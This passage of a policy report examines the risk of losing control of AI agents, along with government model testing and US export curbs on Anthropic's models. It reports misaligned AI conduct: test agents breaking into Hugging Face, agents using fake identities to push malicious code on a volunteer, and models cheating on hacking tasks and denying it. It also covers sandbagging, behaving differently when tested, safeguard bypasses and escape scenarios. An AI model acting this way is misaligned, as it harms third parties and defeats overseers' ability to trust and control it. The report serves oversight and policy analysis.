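Outsiders may be even less likely to notice a problem inside an AI developer. AI companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and Rosen and Covino describe the testing of such models as "voluntary and uneven". The people best placed to detect a problem therefore also have a commercial reason to carry on.

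Once people noticed, however, they acted quickly. Hugging Face needed only two days to remove the agents' access, and it did not have to negotiate with them or find them in the physical world. Sceptics can reasonably expect a faster response to the next incident, since developers and possible victims now know what to look for.

The July agents were also easy to study because they left tens of thousands of readable messages and files. An agent trying to survive would have reason to leave fewer such records. The Euronews headline that such agents "could evade every kill switch" would be true only if copies were running where nobody could switch them off. A company could cut the power if all the copies were in its data centre, but if they were on stolen accounts in six countries, dozens of companies and police forces might have to act at nearly the same time without missing a copy.

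### How the premises combine

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true, so doubt about any of them makes it less likely. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, since neither MI5 nor MI6 has offered its own, but they show how fairly small differences of opinion about the premises can greatly change the result.

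More capable models would strengthen several premises of the argument at once, because a model that is better at hacking is also better at stealing money, copying itself and avoiding detection. Someone who doubts the first premise today may therefore have to reassess most of the argument after the release of one much more capable model.

The third premise has the least support from real events. Agents have taken money and access that were not theirs, but none is publicly known to have paid for its own computing power. If investigators found an agent that had supported itself for a month, the case for treating AI systems as threat actors would be much stronger.

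Passive loss of control can happen even if the first three premises are false. The council could become unable to manage without its housing agent even if the agent were mediocre, obedient and confined to one computer. Passive loss is less dramatic than active loss and probably more likely, but it falls outside the usual work of an intelligence agency because there is no adversary to find.

### The sceptics' case

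AI systems depend on people to make their chips, supply their electricity, repair their data centres and provide their internet access. An agent that did serious harm would give all these people a reason to cut it off. It could not build its own power station, and persuading or paying people to help it would create witnesses.

This is a good argument that an AI system will not replace humanity soon, but a weaker argument that one could not become hard to remove. The Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, depended entirely on other people's machines and was still infecting some of them years later. The comparison is limited because a worm can run on an ordinary computer, while a capable model needs expensive hardware. But defenders could not turn off the internet to remove Conficker, and they would face the same problem with an agent hidden among the servers that hospitals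 and banks use.

Sceptics also object that the most alarming evidence comes from artificial tests. Researchers put models in situations where blackmail may be one of the few ways to reach a goal. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and given them impossible tasks. Behaviour in such conditions is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would resist its owner.

The objection is right about frequency, but artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are. Rosen and Covino note that models increasingly show awareness of being evaluated, and this might make them behave better. The July test's artificial design helps explain why the agents attacked, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a real break-in.

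Warnings about future systems may draw attention and money away from present harms. The House of Lords Library cites a 2023 article in *The Economist* whose headline called fears of AI's existential risk "overdone". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess make a related complaint about priorities, arguing that McCallum's 2026 update addressed the threat from algorithm-driven echo chambers only superficially. They do not dismiss loss of control, but an annual speech and an agency's budget can each cover only a limited number of subjects.

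Studying escaped agents takes analysts' time away from investigating intrusions such as the autumn's break-ins. Practical defences compete much less, because narrow permissions, logs that agents cannot alter and a tested way to shut an agent off would help against hackers, hijacking and escape alike. Governments can justify these measures without settling whether the sceptics are right, but a ban on superintelligent AI would be hard to justify to someone who accepted the sceptics' case.

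### RAND Europe's emergency plan

The British government commissioned RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, to study how to prepare for a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that failures in advanced models could disrupt essential services and infrastructure. The report came out on 30 July 2025, almost a year before the Hugging Face attack. The table compares its main recommendations, as the House of Lords Library summarises them, with what happened in 2026.

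| Stage | Proposal | The OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs that reveal it | A team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled a later incident did not know how significant they were |
| Escalation | Developers follow set procedures for raising the alarm, while governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers | The industry had no standard for reporting misalignment, and the victim disclosed the attack first |
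| Containment | Developers prepare measures that are quick and flexible | Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI later blocked models from the live internet during training and testing |

A shared definition of loss of control might have helped most. If OpenAI had decided in advance that unauthorised internet access by test agents was a sign of lost control, the team that saw it in May would have known whom to tell, and the tests might have stopped.

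The plan works best when an agent has a developer who can be found and is willing to act. It offers less help against an agent that a criminal has built on an open-weight model and abandoned. The companies whose machines the agent was using would then have to stop it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has proposed making cloud companies legally liable for escaped AI systems that run on their hardware, which would encourage the companies to look for them. The center also wants countries to agree on off switches that they could use together. These switches would need very strong protection, since an enemy who gained control of one could shut down working systems.

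### How far governments have adopted such plans

Britain has some of the necessary institutions. One AISI team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit actions that an AI monitor has flagged. Another funds research on keeping models aligned with what people intend. The technology department has a Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks. But when the House of Lords Library published its briefing, Britain had no AI-specific law, and so no AI-specific duty to report a loss of control.

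Lawmakers elsewhere have begun to refer explicitly to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's AI Act and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The California law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to RAND Europe's proposal for compulsory reporting. It requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Reports on that timescale would help officials learn from an incident but not contain one like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in two days.

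In Washington, most of the detailed plans are still proposals. Rosen and Covino want a council that would meet when an AI incident became severe enough, and a reserve of experts with security clearance it could call on. They suggest that ODNI develop a list of warning signs tied to particular responses. They also want the Commerce Department's testing centre to examine models for loss-of-control risks, with a budget of at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

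Countries have made the least progress in preparing together. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, Britain, the United States, China and other countries recognised that AI could pose "unintended issues of control" and agreed that understanding such risks was urgent. The declaration set out no emergency procedure, and Metreweli was still calling for a hotline three years later.

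## Government testing of models before release

Most plans for containing a dangerous AI agent depend on someone finding out what the underlying model can do, preferably before it is widely released. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Government testers in Britain and the United States also get early access to new models, but only because the developers agree to give it.

### What a national security evaluation measures

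A national security evaluation measures abilities that could help someone attack a country or its people, such as hacking or designing weapons. Testers mainly set two kinds of hacking task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, such as the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI used in July, the model has to exploit a weakness in one system and retrieve a flag. On a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, from mapping the network to taking it over.

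Testers grade tasks partly by how long a human expert would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes in 80% of attempts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and two models from that spring exceeded the faster trend.

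Testers want to know the most a model can do, because a determined attacker would try to get the same out of it. They ask the developer to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, give the agent the tools a human attacker would have, let it work for a long time and repeat the task. These steps all raise the model's score. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, models kept making progress as their token limit rose to 100 million, so a model that looks harmless in a short test may have run out of time.

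The result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, which has its filters on. It may also understate what an attacker with better tools than the testers had could achieve.

### Long attacks and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent must pass five stages to complete an intrusion and has an 80% chance of passing each. It completes all five in about 33% (0.8⁵) of its attempts. A tester who ran it once would probably see it fail, but over ten independent attempts it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

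Real attempts are not independent. If the agent lacks a skill it needs at the third stage, it will get stuck there every time. Defenders who notice the first attempt can change the passwords before the second. In an extreme case, an agent might always succeed against a third of networks and never against the rest. Its success rate on a randomly chosen network would still be about 33%, but ten attempts on that network would do no better than one. Earlier attempts can also help later ones, as in July, when OpenAI's agents left one another notes about what had worked.

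A small gain in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing a long attack. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and any failure ends it, an agent that passes each step 96% of the time will finish about 27% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. This helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to easy within months.

### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos

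The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and initially restricted to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

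Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial machinery. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the machinery. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that range before.

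Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

Other models soon caught up. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also took under 11 minutes to finish a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. Sceptics used GPT-5.5's results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled all the public evidence on the question. Outsiders could debate this only because AISI and others had published their results.

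### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route for a model to find (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

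| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
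| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before.

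Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this about one time in twenty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports two conditions that favoured the model: a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. An alert team would have had hours to react to a typical run, far longer than in the fastest intrusions of the autumn. Still, the result removes much of the reassurance in AISI's earlier caveats, because Zero Energy followed many of the practices that agencies recommend to companies.

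Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Two models now solve it every time, so AISI can use it to compare their skill at breaking in only by time and cost.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. By then, OpenAI had told customers it believed the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. AISI said its results supported that rating.

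### When the agents left the test

Testing models with few restrictions has its own risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

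The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

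The agents had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. AISI also found that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. Their situation resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's July test, but the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had no need to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

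The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had limited internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A real attacker's agent can look up anything online, so tests that limit internet access may underestimate what such an agent can do.

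### How testing became American policy

The American programme began with private agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. That November, the centre set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring in specialists from elsewhere in government, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The centre is small and civilian, with few experts of its own on subjects such as nuclear weapons, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

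On 5 May 2026, the centre, by then known as CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

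CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. One of its published evaluations, from September 2025, compared agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with agents built on American models. In prompt injection tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow the planted instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malicious software in the simulation.

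On 10 June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI still issues guidance on testing methods.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Accounts of the abandoned draft conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, but BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*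 (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, quotes a former counsel to the vice president who called the 90-day period voluntary.

Section 3 of the signed order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a "voluntary framework" and rules out using that section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer may give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners", who might receive it well before the public does. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release, whatever the testers find.

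A "covered frontier model" is one that reaches a certain level of advanced cyber capability on a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the definition covers only cyber capability, it would exclude a model that was exceptionally good at helping people design a biological virus but ordinary at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

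| Body | Main tasks under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework, and decides which models are "covered" |
| CISA | Issues binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' systems, helps others such as rural hospitals to get cyber security tools, and works on the benchmark and framework |
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and works on the benchmark and framework |

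The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role and never mentions CAISI. The president gave the central decision to an intelligence agency, even though the government's civilian testers had held agreements with developers for nearly two years.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the voluntary arrangement could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Congress or a later president could build on it, but neither could use section 3 as it stands to require a licence.

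### The framework that officials did not publish

The White House said it had finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, officials went through it with major AI companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that officials had no plans to publish it. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, so classification alone doesn't explain why the White House withheld it.

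Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who attended the meetings. They told the news site Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The executive order did not distinguish between open and closed models.

Leaving out open-weight models creates a large gap in testing. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and that the lag had since shortened, at least for capabilities up to February 2026. An ability that worries the NSA in a closed model could therefore be free to download within a year. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, so testing beforehand is more valuable for these models than for closed ones.

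The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before officials presented it. Officials did not let the invited companies scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that uninvited developers might have to decide whether to join the scheme without being briefed on it. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start.

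Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies were also left guessing about the American framework. If British testers don't know how the Americans define a dangerous model, the two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model without knowing why.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under freedom-of-information law. It received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to AI critic Gary Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September.

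### Britain and the American states

Testing is also voluntary in Britain, so neither government can make a developer take part. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that comparing Mythos with older models on the same tests helped AISI to judge Anthropic's claims. AISI publishes many of its findings and the conditions behind them. It also published an account of its own failure in July.

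This openness depends partly on developers' goodwill. A developer that disliked a published result could refuse AISI access to its next model, and Britain has no AI law that would prevent this. Nothing in the published results suggests that AISI has softened its conclusions to keep its access, but outsiders could not easily tell from the reports alone.

American states are using legal duties instead. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, though a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first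 such state requirement.

Reports and audits serve a different purpose from testing. A report comes after something has gone wrong. An annual audit can show whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but it may happen months after the developer has released a new model. Companies must comply with these laws, though, whereas the federal framework is voluntary.

### Whether secrecy makes the tests better

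One argument for classified testing is that the NSA studies real attackers and knows about methods and defences that companies may not, so it should be able to set more realistic tests. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, but an intelligence agency can help with a test without the scores being kept secret. Britain's NCSC, which is also part of an intelligence agency, reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and AISI could still publish the scores.

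Keeping the test tasks secret has clearer benefits. A developer could deliberately or accidentally train a model on published tasks, and the score would then show how well the model had learned the answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read about their own test online. A detailed solution could also teach hackers a new method. The case for keeping thresholds secret is weaker. A developer that knows a threshold could adjust its model to score just below it, but developers need to know the threshold to plan for it.

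Secrecy is hardest to justify for the results. A hacker learns almost nothing from a success rate of 12 out of 12, and anyone with access to a released model can test it themselves. But foreign spies might use a report on an unreleased model to decide which company to steal from. Publishing after the launch, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, avoids most of that danger.

Without publication, few people can find mistakes. Zero Energy's setup error is publicly known because AISI disclosed it. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could lead the agency to overlook a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers, who would have more reason to challenge an unfavorable result than a reassuring one. Cleared auditors who reran a sample of the tests and reported to Congress could catch both kinds of error without revealing the tasks.

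Classified testing also requires developers to hand over their models. Five major companies had agreements with CAISI by May. Joining the framework gives a company a say in which partners receive its model early, and refusing would look bad after the incidents of the summer. But developers that care least about safety or are in the greatest hurry are the most likely to stay away, and their models may most need testing. If a government can't require access, it also has to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

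### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test is of limited use if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. It might notice that a supposed company has no customers, or that the task ends with finding a flag, as hacking exercises often do. Suppose a model breaks rules in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and breaks none in those. The testers would see a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure.

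A model that recognises a test of its abilities might also do badly on purpose, so low scores are less trustworthy than high ones. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could break into Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure is slightly less reassuring than it looks, even though it probably failed because it was not good enough.

Models can also get high scores by cheating. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks that had clear rules and an intended solution. All five used shortcuts or prohibited actions, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. If testers count only completed tasks, they may credit a model with a skill it didn't use.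 They have to read the record of what the model did because they can't rely on its own account.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. An agent that thinks the people it is deceiving are fictional may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. After its July incident, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence so far as mixed.

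Classified tasks make it a little harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, because it can't have read about them. It can still recognise a simulated network from other clues. Testers could disguise tests as ordinary work, or compare a model's behaviour during tests with its behaviour in real use. Independent researchers could look for signs of recognition that government testers had missed, but only if they had access to the test records.

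### Models that stay inside the company

The order ties the government's period of access to a model's planned release, so if a company never plans to release a model, there is no release date to tie that period to. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but they don't have to ask. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an internal model.

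A model can do harm before it has any customers, because its developer might use it for months to write software or run experiments, with access to valuable code and powerful computers. AISI concluded from its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

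Governments could cover this gap by asking for access to a model before the company first uses it on its own systems. That moment is harder to identify than a launch, because companies often test early versions while training continues. A practical trigger would be the first time a company gives an agent permission to change the company's code or security settings, since someone has to grant that permission and can record the date.

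## Government limits on who may use a model

The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 gives the government no power to stop a model's release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export law instead, and Anthropic's two most capable models went offline for everyone.

### Four kinds of access control

Safeguards limit what a model will do, whoever is asking. Access controls limit who can ask.

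| Control | How it works | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Chosen users, usually defenders, get the model before anyone else | The developer |
| Identity checks | Customers prove who they are or what they do before they can use the model or its riskier functions | The developer, or a company that resells access |
| Export licence | The developer needs permission before it gives foreigners access | The government |
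| Order to block or withdraw | The developer may not offer the model to anyone | The government or a court |

A developer can start a staged release or an identity check on its own and change the terms in a day, but its competitors don't have to do the same. A licence requirement is in principle milder than an order to withdraw a model, because Americans can keep using the model. In June 2026, however, a licence requirement had the same effect as a withdrawal order, because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

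### What counts as an export

American export law covers designs as well as goods, and it can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in Seattle emails the design of a controlled machine to Toronto, she has exported the design. If she shows it to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, she has made a "deemed export", which the law treats like sending the design to Canada. The rules also cover sending the design on from Toronto to Berlin (a "reexport") or passing it to someone else within Canada (an "in-country transfer").

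The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. It usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter of a listed product. It can also send an "is-informed letter", which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. BIS can therefore act faster with a letter than with a rule, but fewer people check its reasoning first.

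### Mythos for chosen defenders

Anthropic began with a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The NSA did too, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

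Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power that might have slowed the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied the shortage (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

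On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked closely with the US government beforehand, so officials had probably dropped their objection. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

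On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was only for trusted partners and had fewer. Because both used the same underlying model, an ordinary customer who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same hacking ability as a Mythos 5 user.

### The letter of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies had also called the administration by Friday morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

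Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An administration official told Axios colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic complained that he gave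 no specific details.

The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic might have asked customers for passports if it had had a few weeks' notice, although it said the ban affected a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig now advise AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

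### What the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model that the order did not affect.

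Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

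Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what might follow. Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, which unlock something probably harmless, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5, but that people would probably find some in the future. A cautious official could take a minor bypass as an early warning of a universal one.

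This reasoning would justify banning every model on sale, because they all have some weakness of this kind. An administration official distinguished Mythos from the others, telling Axios that they did not surpass the bar it had set. A bypass does matter more when the model is more capable. But Amazon's bypass had not given access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, at least by Anthropic's account.

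### How Anthropic regained access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 remained under the ban.

The same day, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). But OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

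Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. If it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a different one.

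CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". This account comes from the company under test because CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings by then. If it is accurate, the safeguards that Amazon got past were already strong, which raises a question about the original ban.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

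### Which judgements lay behind each decision

| Decision | Basis that officials or the company have described | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to a wider Mythos release, April | Officials' worries about security and computing power | Whether any agency had assessed the proposed partners |
| Licence requirement, 12 June | BIS's evaluation of the risks of spreading the models | That Amazon's report prompted it |
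| Mythos 5 for approved organisations, 26 June | The Commerce Department's evaluation of "diversion risks" (the chance that the wrong people would get the model) | Which new safeguards or promises changed the evaluation |
| Withdrawal of the controls, 30 June | A further evaluation by BIS, and CAISI's tests of the safeguards | That the NSA and the Pentagon approved |

Kessler told the House committee that the June letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Amazon's report is still the most likely trigger, because the letter came a day later and officials told Anthropic they were worried about a bypass.

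When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI examined the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler confirmed that other agencies did not conduct a review, so the NSA's view at the time is unknown. On 27 June, the NSA and the Pentagon still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had judged it safe (Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026)). Lutnick lifted the ban three days later, which suggests that both had agreed.

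The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on the military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the ban as further political punishment. The quick settlement and the similar request to OpenAI suggest that this was not the whole explanation, though the feud could have made officials less patient.

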